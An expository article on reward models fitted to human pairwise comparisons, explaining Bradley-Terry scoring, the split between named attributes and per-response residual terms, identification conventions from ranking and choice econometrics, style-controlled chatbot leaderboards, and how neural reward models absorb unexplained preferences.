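# Unexplained per-option terms in reward models learned from human comparisons

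## From human comparisons to a reward score with an unexplained part

A reward model is a statistical model, nearly always a neural network, that gives each response to a prompt a single score. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and AI developers fit the model to these choices, which pushes the scores of the chosen responses above those of the rejected ones. The developers then train a language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers rely on it most where no program can check an answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public collection of over 40,000 human-judged samples, give the example of story-writing, where creativity, pace and plot all affect which story people prefer and none is easy to verify.

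An analyst can explain part of a response's reward score by measuring properties such as its length, its factual accuracy, and whether it refuses the request. Subtracting what those properties contribute generally leaves an amount specific to that response, called the residual term. It could reflect human judgement too subtle to put into words, or a property the analyst failed to include.

### One choice and its score

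Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each wrote one in February 2025 from the same prompt. Both poems have eight lines and about fifty words, and both stay on the subject. The first uses steady rhymed couplets, while the second rhymes only occasionally and has a line about the fish's three-second memory.

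Suppose a rater picks the first poem and explains that it rhymes properly. It does, but that doesn't fully explain the choice, because the same rater would reject many other poems that rhyme just as well. Something else about this poem also counted, perhaps its closing image or something the rater couldn't identify.

The usual route from such choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry; *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) traces the idea back at least to Zermelo in 1929. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then

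P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response. A difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to that of another response to the same prompt.

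Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula from an account of how people choose. The rater perceives r plus a separate random error ε for each response, and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), their difference follows the logistic curve, which gives the formula. In this account, the 27% of choices that go to the lower-scoring response are cases where the errors outweighed the gap in r.

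Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe the standard construction of a reward model. A language model processes the prompt and the response, and one added linear layer converts its internal vector at the end of the response into a single number. For each comparison the training procedure computes the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and adjusts the network to reduce it. If the chosen response already scores 1 higher, the loss is 0.31; if it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. The only human input to this loss is which response won. The HelpSteer2 raters also wrote down why they chose as they did, but those sentences play no part in it.

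Once fitted, the reward model replaces the rater. The policy, which is the AI system in training, produces responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀. Zeng and colleagues show that, with a penalty of strength β, the best achievable policy gives each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). At β = 0.5, a one-point lead over another response multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7.4. Because the formula uses only the total score, a point that nobody can explain changes the policy as much as a point earned by accuracy.

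### The attribute part and the residual term

The split itself is one line of algebra:

r(x, y) = b·a(x, y) + u(x, y).

Here a is a list of numbers, one for each named attribute of the response, and b is a list of their weights. The attribute part of the score, b·a, is the sum of each attribute multiplied by its weight. The residual term u is the full score minus b·a. It has one value per option, where an option is one response to one prompt.

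In the goldfish example, suppose the first poem's reward score is one point higher than the second's. Steady rhyme accounts for 0.4 of that lead, and the poems tie on every other listed attribute. The attribute part alone would then predict that 60% of raters prefer the first poem. The residual gap of 0.6 raises that to the actual figure of 73%. If "closing image" were added to the list, some of that 0.6 might move into the attribute part, so u depends on the list of attributes as well as on the response.

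Statisticians who study rankings use the same equation. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022) gives each item a score equal to a weighted sum of its measured features plus an "intrinsic score" that the features cannot explain. A later paper, *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (2024), assumes that features fully explain the scores of most items and that only a small fraction have a nonzero intrinsic score. Whether this assumption suits written responses is an open question.

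Both u and the random error ε stand for things the analyst did not measure, but u stays the same across raters while ε varies. If a thousand independent raters compare the two poems, the errors largely cancel, and the share choosing the first poem stays near 73%. A model without the residual term u predicts 60%, and sampling error with that many raters is only about 1.5 percentage points. More raters would make the 13-point gap more certain but not smaller. SAS's software manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* includes both terms in one equation, with a constant for each option, defined as the average effect of all factors left out of the model, and a separate error that varies from one chooser to the next.

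The word "average" matters in that definition because two raters may have settled and opposite tastes in poetry. When developers pool many raters' choices into one score, u captures only the taste that raters share on balance. The rest, which is substantial, looks like random error. Agreement among the HelpSteer2 raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.489 in the raw data. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.878 by keeping the three closest judgements for each pair, then discarding pairs with a wide spread and pairs that averaged out to a tie. A reward model fitted to the cleaned data is therefore trained on much less disagreement than the raters expressed.

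### Where economists met the same problem

The decomposition is older than language models. Economists who study choice have dealt with unexplained utility since the 1970s, and in the Stanford lecture slides *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo equates the "utility" of choice models with the "reward" of reinforcement learning.

Travel researchers of that decade wanted to predict whether people would drive or take the bus. They measured factors like car ownership and distance to the bus line, and many also added an alternative-specific constant, a number attached to "bus" or "car" itself. Tardiff (1978), in *The Use of Alternative Specific Constants in Choice Modeling*, argued that leaving out this constant can distort the model's other coefficients. In his simplest example, 10% of men and 10% of women ride the bus, so sex makes no difference. A model without a constant must predict 50% for the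 group coded zero, here the men. To fit the women, it then needs a coefficient of −2.2 on sex, a large effect that does not exist. If the model includes a constant, the constant is −2.2 and the sex coefficient is zero.

Tardiff also had survey data on 217 people in the Santa Monica and West Los Angeles area. Dropping the constant from the model of this data flipped the sign of the sex coefficient (insignificant either way) and made the occupation variable statistically insignificant, but barely changed the overall fit. Similarly, an analyst who ignores u in a reward model may get the weights b wrong without seeing a problem in the model's accuracy. Tardiff's proofs assume that everyone chooses from the same set of alternatives, which is not true of raters who each see different pairs of responses, though he expected similar results in that case.

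He read a large constant as a sign that the theory was missing something about that mode of travel. He also considered what constant to give a mode that does not exist yet. Daniel McFadden, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on choice, faced this problem when he forecast demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway before it opened. By his account in Access Magazine, his team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973 and went back to the same people in 1975, once trains were running. Tardiff reports that, for the missing constant, McFadden assumed rail would resemble existing public transport. With language models the problem is permanent, because a given response may appear in one comparison and never again, whereas commuters choose among the same few modes every morning. A reward model therefore has to infer any residual value from the text itself.

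*Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 1995) estimates the residual from twenty years of American car sales. In the simplest version of the model, a car's value to a buyer is a weighted sum of its measured characteristics and price, plus an unobserved quality ξ specific to the car and an error specific to that buyer and car. Buyers and manufacturers know ξ, but the economist doesn't. Without ξ the model fails because, as with the thousand raters, there are so many buyers that sampling error is far too small to explain why actual market shares differ from predicted ones.

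A second problem is that manufacturers charge more for cars that people want for unmeasured reasons, so ξ and price rise together, and an analysis that omits ξ gets the effect of price wrong. Length could cause the same problem in a reward model if longer responses also tend to be better in ways nobody measured. Berry and colleagues point out that even a separate constant for every car would not solve this, because the constant would combine measured and unmeasured quality, and separating them requires further assumptions. Likewise, r combines measured and unmeasured quality, which can't be separated without further assumptions.

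### What the residual term can hold

For cars, Berry and colleagues use ξ to cover two very different things: "the difficult to quantify aspects of style, prestige, reputation" and quantifiable characteristics that were missing from their data. For a reward model, ξ covers at least four different things.

A tacit preference is one that shows in a rater's choices but that the rater cannot put into words. It is the most interesting candidate because a reward model might learn it even though a written list of criteria would miss it. The rater who likes the first goldfish poem and can only add that it "just works" may have such a preference.

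Much of u may reflect ordinary properties that anyone could name but nobody listed. The HelpSteer2 raters scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but not for rhyme or humour. Unlisted combinations of properties also contribute to u. If accuracy counts for more in medical answers than in jokes, a plain weighted sum cannot express that, and the discrepancy goes into u until someone adds the combination to the list.

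Raters also have biases, and Lambert includes the annotator's psychology and culture, and even the interface, among the things a reward model compresses into one number. A bias ends up in the residual u only if it favours something unlisted, such as a confident tone; a bias towards long answers goes into the weight on length if length is on the list. Some biases depend on the layout of the screen. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of comparisons and the first won 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses, or that raters favour whatever they read last. If the second explanation is right, some responses got credit for their position. Choice records alone can't be used to separate a bias from a tacit preference, because the difference is whether the rater, or someone else, would stand by the preference on reflection.

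The estimate of u, though not u itself, also includes noise that the model has fitted. If a model has a free residual value for every response, and a response appears in only one comparison and wins it, the loss keeps falling as the score gap widens. The best fit therefore pushes the gap towards infinity because of one click, which may have been a mistake. Real reward models share parameters across all responses, which limits this effect, but they can still learn chance patterns in the data.

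This mixture is why "not on the analyst's list" and "not statable by the rater" are separate claims. The first is about the analyst's spreadsheet, and the second about a person's knowledge of their own reasons. Each can hold without the other:

| | The rater can state it | The rater cannot state it |
|---|---|---|
| **On the analyst's list** | Picks the accurate answer and gives accuracy as the reason | Picks longer answers without noticing, while the analyst counts words |
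| **Not on the list** | Picks the poem that rhymes, where nobody measured rhyme | Picks the poem that "just works" |

Only the bottom row can enter u, and only its right-hand cell is both unexplained and tacit. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness score. These preferences need not be tacit, because the tie was on only one of five attributes, a five-point scale rounds off small differences, and the raters wrote a justification for each preference. How far such justifications give the real causes of a choice is a separate empirical question.

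The size of u is therefore a poor measure of how much human preference is tacit. It is too high when the list of attributes is short, because u then includes reasons that raters could have given if asked. It can also be too low, because a tacit preference that correlates with a listed attribute, like the unnoticed preference for length, is counted in b instead.

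## When comparisons can separate named attributes from the residual term

Suppose an analyst knows exactly how often people prefer each response to every other, with no sampling error at all. Even then, the analyst can't tell how much of a response's score comes from its length and how much from the residual term u. Start from the split r = b·a + u and pick any list of numbers c, one for each attribute. Add c to the weights and subtract c·a from each residual:

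(b + c)·a + (u − c·a) = b·a + u = r.

The scores have not changed, so neither have the choice probabilities. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. Infinitely many values of b and u fit the data equally well, so neither is identified.

With n options and d attributes, the model has n residuals and d weights. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, and n scores have only n − 1 independent differences. The analyst must therefore set d + 1 numbers by assumption, one for each attribute and one for the overall level of the scores.

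Fixing the overall level of the scores does not affect the choice probabilities. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) compares the two usual ways to do this, making all the scores sum to zero or setting one reference option's score to zero. Only the standard errors differ. A poor choice of reference option spreads uncertainty to all the others, while the zero-sum rule tends to keep it on the options with few comparisons. The d numbers for the attributes matter far more, because they determine the effect that the analyst reports for length.

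Take five responses to one prompt. Their lengths are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, counted in hundreds of words above the shortest, and unlimited comparisons have shown that their scores are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3. Each of the last four columns is a split that fits these scores perfectly:

| Length | Score | Residual if length has weight −1 | Residual if weight 0 | Residual if weight 0.5 | Residual if weight 0.7 |
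|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |

(The last column adds 0.2 to every score, which leaves the differences between scores unchanged.) The longest response leads the second longest by 1.5 points, so 82% of raters prefer it. With a length weight of 0.5, length contributes 0.5 of that lead and the residual contributes 1. With a weight of 0.7, they contribute 0.7 and 0.8. The comparisons also can't rule out a weight of −1, so an analyst who thinks length is a fault can claim that the longest response won despite its length, because of a residual advantage of 2.5.

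### Making residuals uncorrelated with the attributes

In *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, Fan, Hou and Yu choose among these splits with two rules. Their covariate-assisted ranking estimation (CARE) model requires the residuals to sum to zero and to be orthogonal to every attribute. Orthogonal means that multiplying each option's residual by its value of the attribute and adding up the products gives zero. The two rules supply the d + 1 missing equations, and the paper proves that they identify the model as long as no attribute is constant across the options or a weighted sum of the others.

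For the five responses, orthogonality gives length a weight of 0.7. The residuals 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.4 and 0.4 sum to zero, and so do their products with length (0, 0, −0.4, −1.2 and 1.6). This is the ordinary least-squares line through the scores. It has the smallest possible sum of squared residuals, so the named attributes account for as much of the score as a weighted sum can.

That generosity has a cost. Suppose the true weight of length is 0.5, and the longest response contains a superb worked example worth 1 point that nobody listed as an attribute. The true residuals are then 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. They tend to rise with length, and a least-squares line through them has a slope of 0.2. Orthogonality adds this slope to the true weight:

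orthogonal weight = true weight + slope of the true residual on the attribute = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

In general, orthogonality attributes to length any unstated merit that correlates with length. Padding the fourth response with a hundred extra words will raise its score by 0.5, but the orthogonal weight predicts 0.7. The same caution applies to whitening, which makes several reward signals uncorrelated with one another.

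The orthogonal weight also depends on which responses are in the data. Removing the longest response lowers the weight to 0.5 and makes every residual zero, although nobody's taste has changed.

Once the analyst accepts the convention, estimation is straightforward if each option has been in many comparisons. Fan and colleagues show that the largest error among the estimated residuals is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per option, and grows only slowly with the number of options. Typical preference datasets have far fewer comparisons per option, and a response may appear in only one.

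### Allowing only a few residuals

The same three statisticians try a different convention in *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores*. At most k of the n options may have a nonzero residual. The paper's condition for identification is

2k + d + 1 ≤ n.

With five responses and one attribute, k can be 1. The sparse split then has a weight of 0.5, and only the longest response has a residual. Any other weight leaves at least three responses with residuals.

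To see where the condition comes from, suppose two splits, each with at most k nonzero residuals, give the same scores up to a constant. The difference between their residuals must then be a weighted sum of the attributes plus a constant. This difference is nonzero for at most 2k options, so it is zero for at least n − 2k. In the example, the difference is a straight-line function of length that is zero at three or more different lengths. Such a line must be zero everywhere, so the two splits are the same.

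The count alone isn't enough, because the argument also needs the options to differ in their attributes. The paper therefore assumes that the table of attributes is "non-degenerate". Suppose the only attribute is refusal, and one response out of a thousand refuses and scores 2 points below the others. The analyst can give refusal a weight of −2, or give refusal no weight and that response a residual of −2. Both splits fit equally well with at most one nonzero residual. For its estimation results, the paper also requires that no single option dominate the variation in the attributes, which rules out this case. Anyone studying a rare attribute in preference data should check whether one option dominates in this way.

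To find the sparse split, Fan and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute residuals. In the example, the sum is 1 when the weight is 0.5 and 1.2 when the weight is 0.7, so the penalty favours 0.5. The penalty also shrinks the estimated residuals towards zero, which they correct for afterwards.

Assuming sparsity gives the right answer if four of the responses are unremarkable and one has a quality that the named attributes don't capture. If raters' unstated tastes instead affect every response a little, the true residuals might be 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.4 and 0.4. Assuming sparsity would then produce too low a weight for length and one spurious outlier. The second case seems more likely for written responses, since almost any sentence can please or irritate a reader.

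The choice of convention also changes how much of the variation length explains. The squared deviations of the five scores from their average add up to 5.3. In the orthogonal split, length accounts for 4.9 of this, or 92%. In the sparse split, it accounts for 2.5, or 47%, while the residuals account for 0.8 and the remaining 2.0 comes from the overlap between length and the residuals. The explained variation from a least-squares fit is therefore the most that a weighted sum of the listed attributes could account for, and their true share may be much lower.

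### Treating residuals as random draws

Turner and Firth's BradleyTerry2, an add-on package for the statistics language R, uses a less strict convention. Its guide, CRAN's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), models each option's score as a weighted sum of its attributes plus a residual, which statisticians call a random effect. The residuals are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independently of one another and of the attributes. The software estimates σ along with the weights.

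With the five scores known exactly, the random-effects model also gives length a weight of 0.7, but with a different uncertainty. In the CARE model, 0.7 is the weight by definition, and unlimited comparisons determine it exactly. In the random-effects model, it is an estimate from five draws, with a standard error of about 0.12, so the sparse answer of 0.5 is less than two standard errors away. Reducing this uncertainty requires more responses, not more raters. As responses are added, the estimate converges to the true weight only if the independence assumption holds. If longer responses tend to have more unstated merit, it converges to a wrong weight while its standard error keeps shrinking.

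The guide applies the model to fights between Augrabies flat lizards. With body length as the only attribute, the residual standard deviation σ is 1.13. This is large enough that a lizard whose residual is one standard deviation above that of an equally long opponent wins about 76% of their fights. The guide describes σ as "much reduced" after adding head length and two measurements of throat colour, but its reported value only falls to 1.11. The attributes evidently still leave out most of what makes one lizard beat another.

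The random effect also changed the conclusions about the attributes. An earlier analysis by Whiting and colleagues did not allow for differences between lizards with the same measurements. Including the random effect made the standard errors larger, which affected the statistical significance of the body measurements but not of throat colour. An analyst who estimates attribute weights from preference data without a residual term risks being overconfident about those weights for the same reason.

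### Testing whether there is any residual at all

We can tell whether any residual is nonzero without choosing a convention. If every residual were zero, the scores would lie on a straight line when plotted against length (or on a plane, with more attributes). The five scores don't, so at least one response has a nonzero residual whatever weight we give length, although which response that is depends on the convention.

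In their paper on sparse scores, Fan and colleagues turn this into a statistical test of the hypothesis that all residuals are zero. The analyst fits the sparse model, divides each corrected residual by its standard error, and takes the largest absolute value. To see how large this maximum could get by chance, the analyst multiplies the model's prediction errors by random numbers from a normal distribution, recomputes the maximum, and repeats this a few hundred times. The test rejects the hypothesis if the real maximum exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

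The test was tried on simulated data with 200 options and three attributes. When all the true residuals were zero, it kept false alarms to the intended 5% rate. When five options had residuals of about 0.09 to 0.14, it detected that some were nonzero in all 100 runs. Residuals that small turn an otherwise even comparison into one that the better option wins 52% to 54% of the time. But the simulation used around 16,000 comparisons per option, or 1.6 million in total, while HelpSteer3-Preference has a little over 40,000 samples. The theory behind the test also assumes that each option is compared with many different others, and the guaranteed accuracy of the false-alarm rate improves only slowly as their number grows.

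The real application used records of 50,000 battles between Pokémon, the creatures of the video game. The model covered 757 Pokémon and three attributes: attack strength, durability, and whether the creature was in its "mega evolved" form. The test rejected the hypothesis at every penalty strength used, with a test statistic between 9.3 and 11.0 against critical values between 3.9 and 4.7.

The number of Pokémon with a residual is much less clear, because it depended on the penalty the analyst chose. The model found 505 with the weakest penalty, then 277, 86, 4 and finally none as the penalty increased. Even when the model found none, the test still rejected the hypothesis that all residuals were zero, so the existence of residuals was a robust result.

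When the test rejects a model, the missing part may still be easy to name. The Pokémon model, for example, left out speed and defence ratings. In preference data, the test would reject just as firmly if the effect of length were nonlinear.

### Attributes that change between comparisons

So far, we have assumed that an option's attributes are fixed. If one of its attributes changes from one comparison to the next, the data can identify that attribute's weight without these conventions.

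The standard example is home advantage in baseball, which can be estimated because each team plays some games at home and others away. Suppose raters see the fifth and fourth responses from the example in both orders, and the fifth wins 86% of the time when it comes first and 77% when it comes second. In log-odds, the scale on which scores add up, these are 1.8 and 1.2. The responses themselves don't change, so only position can explain the difference. The average, 1.5, is the gap between their scores, and half the difference, 0.3, is the advantage of coming first. A company that showed every pair in both orders could use this method to check whether raters favour whichever response comes second, which is uncertain from the HelpSteer2 data.

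The CRAN guide makes the same calculation for seven baseball teams. It estimates a home advantage of 0.30, which multiplies the odds of winning by 1.35 and gives the home team a 57.5% chance of beating an equally strong opponent.

In *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, Yan states the general condition. The log-odds that option i beats option j in their k-th comparison are

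sᵢ − sⱼ + g·zᵢⱼₖ,

where sᵢ is a fixed score for option i, z lists the attribute differences in that particular comparison, and g lists their weights. Imagine a table with one row per comparison. Some columns record which two options took part (+1 for one, −1 for the other), and the remaining columns record the attribute differences. With one option's score set to zero, the model is identified if no column is a weighted sum of the others. Mathematicians say that such a table has full column rank, hence the name rank condition.

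The condition fails if the analyst can reproduce an attribute's column by giving each option one fixed number and taking differences. This is always possible for an attribute that never changes within an option, such as the length of each of the five responses, because the fixed number is the attribute itself. Yan uses the weight on an unchanging attribute as his example of a weight that no data can identify. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, distinguish static attributes from dynamic ones on these grounds and note that an option's own score can absorb all the static ones.

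The text of a response is the same for every rater, so its length, accuracy and tone are fixed, while its position on the screen, its loading time and the rater's circumstances can vary. Comparisons of individual responses can therefore identify the effects of these nuisance factors, but they can't separate the weights of the qualities people most want to know about from the residual term without a convention.

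Measuring the nuisances is still worthwhile. In a simulation, Yan gave one side of each comparison an advantage and then fitted a model that ignored it. The errors in the options' scores grew with the size of the advantage, and adding more options didn't remove them. He also found that the estimated weight is biased because the number of unknown scores grows with the data. This bias matters for confidence intervals, and he proposes a correction.

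### Chatbot leaderboards and style control

An analyst can make length a dynamic attribute by defining the option as a whole chatbot instead of one response, because the length of a chatbot's responses varies from prompt to prompt.

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) is a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The site ranks the models by their Bradley-Terry scores. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that hosted the project, introduced a version of the ranking with "style control". *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes the method, which adds four style features to the Bradley-Terry regression: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. In the notation above, s is now a model's score and z is the difference in style between two answers.

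The style-controlled leaderboard reverses the aim of an attribute study. It uses the weights in g to remove the effect of the four features, then ranks models by the residual, the per-model term s. This term stands for everything voters like about a model's answers that the four features don't explain.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect, and the formatting features added little.

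The same two models meet on many prompts and their relative lengths vary, so the regression can estimate the effect of length. But other things vary along with length. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which may make it both longer and better. If voters reward the reasoning, the regression attributes the effect to length, and models that reason at length lose points they deserved. This is another form of the orthogonality problem. Li and colleagues call their analysis observational and say they hope to run randomised trials.

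The length measure creates a subtler problem. It divides the difference between two answers' lengths by their sum, so that 20 extra tokens (roughly, word fragments) count for much more between short answers than between long ones. This is sensible, but it can mislead when lengths never change, as with the five responses. If the shortest three have 100, 200 and 300 words, the normalised difference is −0.33 between the first and second, −0.20 between the second and third, and −0.50 between the first and third. Since −0.33 and −0.20 don't add up to −0.50, no set of fixed scores for the responses has differences that match this column, and the rank condition holds. The weight of length is now identified, and it is exactly zero, because the five scores already explain every choice. This result comes from the formula alone, since no response was observed at a different length. Arena's data do include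 real variation in length within each model, but the example shows that passing a rank check isn't enough to establish that the data can separate length from the scores.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, while its six others, such as those for web development and video, come in one version. In February 2026 it released the ranking software as an open-source package called Arena-Rank. Arena's researchers have also tried "sentiment control", which adjusts for how emotionally expressive an answer is. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Each added control changes what the per-model term means, so two style-controlled rankings are comparable only if they control for the same things.

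### Without the logistic curve

All these methods use a formula for the probability of a choice, nearly always the logistic curve, to turn choice frequencies into score gaps, and the wrong curve can make residuals appear where none exist. Suppose that raters' errors follow a normal distribution and that each extra unit of length adds 1 to a response's score. A response then beats one that is a unit shorter 84% of the time, and one that is two units shorter 98% of the time. The logistic formula converts these frequencies into gaps of 1.67 and 3.76, but the second gap should be twice the first, or 3.34. With enough data, a test based on the logistic curve could therefore reject the hypothesis of zero residuals even though length explains everything.

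*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the curve unspecified. It assumes that the noise is symmetric and independent of the attributes, and estimates the options' scores and the attribute weights without knowing the noise distribution. The estimates approach the true values as the number of options grows, even if each pair has only a fixed number of comparisons. The paper illustrates the method with NBA basketball results.

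Identification now also requires the analyst to fix the scale, because multiplying every score, weight and error by the same positive number leaves all choices unchanged. Analysts usually do this by giving one attribute, the "special regressor", a weight of 1. This attribute must vary continuously, have a positive effect, and have a wide enough range to offset any combination of the other terms, including noise. The remaining attributes must still satisfy a version of the rank condition.

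Song and colleagues use a small example to show why the special regressor's range matters. One option is better than another by 1 point, and the noise is between −1 and 1. The regressor is always above 2 or below −2, so its sign decides every comparison. The results would be the same if the first option's advantage were 0.3 or 0.8, so no amount of data could distinguish these cases. If the regressor can also take values near zero, some comparisons become close, and their results reveal the size of the advantage.

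On a chatbot leaderboard, the difference in length between two answers might serve as the special regressor if it is sometimes large enough to outweigh the biggest gap in quality. Length cannot serve as one for individual responses with fixed texts, because each response's length is fixed too. Without the logistic curve, the original ambiguity between b and u remains, and the scale of the scores also becomes arbitrary.

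## How a neural reward model absorbs the residual term

The ranking methods above give every option its own score. This works for a chatbot leaderboard because each chatbot appears in many comparisons. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena has 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. When the options are single responses, each usually appears in one comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 80,000 responses that is about 900,000, ignoring constant factors, but a typical dataset of that size has 40,000.

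### Scores that grow without limit

If an analyst gives every response a free residual value, a single comparison pushes the gap between the two responses' scores towards infinity. The loss falls to 0.007 at a gap of 5 and to 0.00005 at a gap of 10.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show the damage with an example of three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first option with the second, but only one of the first with the third. The first option has a 73% chance of winning that single comparison, in which case the best-fitting gap between its score and the third option's is plus infinity. The other 27% of the time, the gap is minus infinity, and a policy trained on these scores will always choose the third option, even though its true score is 0.

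A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help. With a fixed set of options, the estimates approach the true scores as comparisons accumulate. But Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-option problem in which the fitted scores have at least a 9% chance of predicting new choices arbitrarily badly. Preference data resemble this case because each new comparison usually adds two new responses. Their remedy gradually replaces recorded outcomes with the model's own predictions, which makes the fit ignore pairs with few comparisons. If every pair has only one comparison and every response has its own free score, this leaves no data to learn from.

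Another defect of free residual values is that they are defined only for responses in the dataset, and almost all the responses a policy produces during training are outside it.

### One readout for every response

A neural reward model has no free value for any response. Write h(x, y) for its internal vector at the end of the response, and w for the weights of its final linear layer, which are the same for every response. Then

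r(x, y) = w·h(x, y).

Some models add a constant to the reward, which cancels when two options are compared. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines two reward models. In one of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, h is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model can represent a residual only through these numbers, so it learns the residual only as far as features of the text predict it.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out what a single comparison does to the score of a response that nobody has compared. Assume that training changes w and leaves the vectors alone. One training step of size η then changes the score of any response y′ to any prompt x′ by

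η · g · h(x′, y′)·(h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

where g is the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome before the step. The score rises if the new response's vector points more towards the chosen response than towards the rejected one.

In a toy example, a network with three features scores the two goldfish poems. The value of η is 0.2, and all weights start at zero, so g is 0.5. The rater picks the first poem.

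| | Steady rhyme | Striking closing image | Joke | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First goldfish poem (chosen) | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Second goldfish poem (rejected) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Unrhymed poem about a lighthouse | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Rhymed advertisement | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |

The winning poem had both rhyme and a closing image, so the network gives each feature a weight of 0.1, even though only rhyme is on the analyst's list. The lighthouse poem, which wasn't part of that comparison, also gains 0.1 because it shares one of these features. The network has absorbed the residual into the same weights as the named attributes, with no record of how much came from each. Later comparisons can correct the weights, for instance if rhymed advertisements keep losing. But if the network has no feature for closing images, the credit for the image goes to the poem's other features.

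Developers usually train the whole network, not only w. Razin and colleagues argue that the same mechanism still operates, and they test it with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses as the winners and four disagreeing ones as the losers, then paraphrased all eight. Reward models built on four small language models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, so they had learned something about agreement that applied to new wording. Rewards spread less reliably to responses with similar meaning on UltraFeedback, a large general preference dataset, where accuracy fell when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish.

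Sharing weights limits the runaway scores but does not eliminate them. A readout with 4,096 weights can generally fit any set of outcomes for up to 4,096 comparisons, including mistaken clicks, and training the whole network makes it possible to fit many more. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 report by Ouyang and colleagues that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can get worse after a single pass through the training data. Memorisation of the training outcomes would explain this.

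Razin and colleagues also describe what happens when w can fit every comparison. In a simplified setting with fixed vectors and one-token responses, the weights keep growing, but their direction approaches that of the smallest weights that put every winner at least 1 point ahead. For the goldfish comparison alone, these smallest weights are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3, and rhyme accounts for a third of the lead. If the network represented rhyme with a 2 instead of a 1, they would be 1/3, 1/6 and −1/6, and rhyme would account for two thirds of the lead, even though the rater's taste is the same. When more than one way of dividing the credit fits the comparisons, the division depends on how strongly the network's earlier training made it represent each feature.

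### When fitted scores approach the true ones

Sun and colleagues ask whether sharing features can recover the right scores even though no response appears twice. Their proof, which they published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, rests on these assumptions:

- Every response has one true score. Raters depart from it through personal biases, and the difference between a rater's biases towards two responses follows the logistic curve, independently in each comparison.
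- The true score depends only on a known, fixed vector that describes the prompt and response, and it changes smoothly with that vector.
- Few comparisons are so lopsided that the outcome is almost certain.
- The network is sparse, its weights are bounded, and training comes close to the best possible fit.

Under these conditions, the error in the predicted choice probabilities shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The gaps between fitted scores then approach the true gaps across most of the range of vectors. The guarantee is strongest for responses with similar scores, because a comparison with a near-certain outcome provides little information about the size of the gap.

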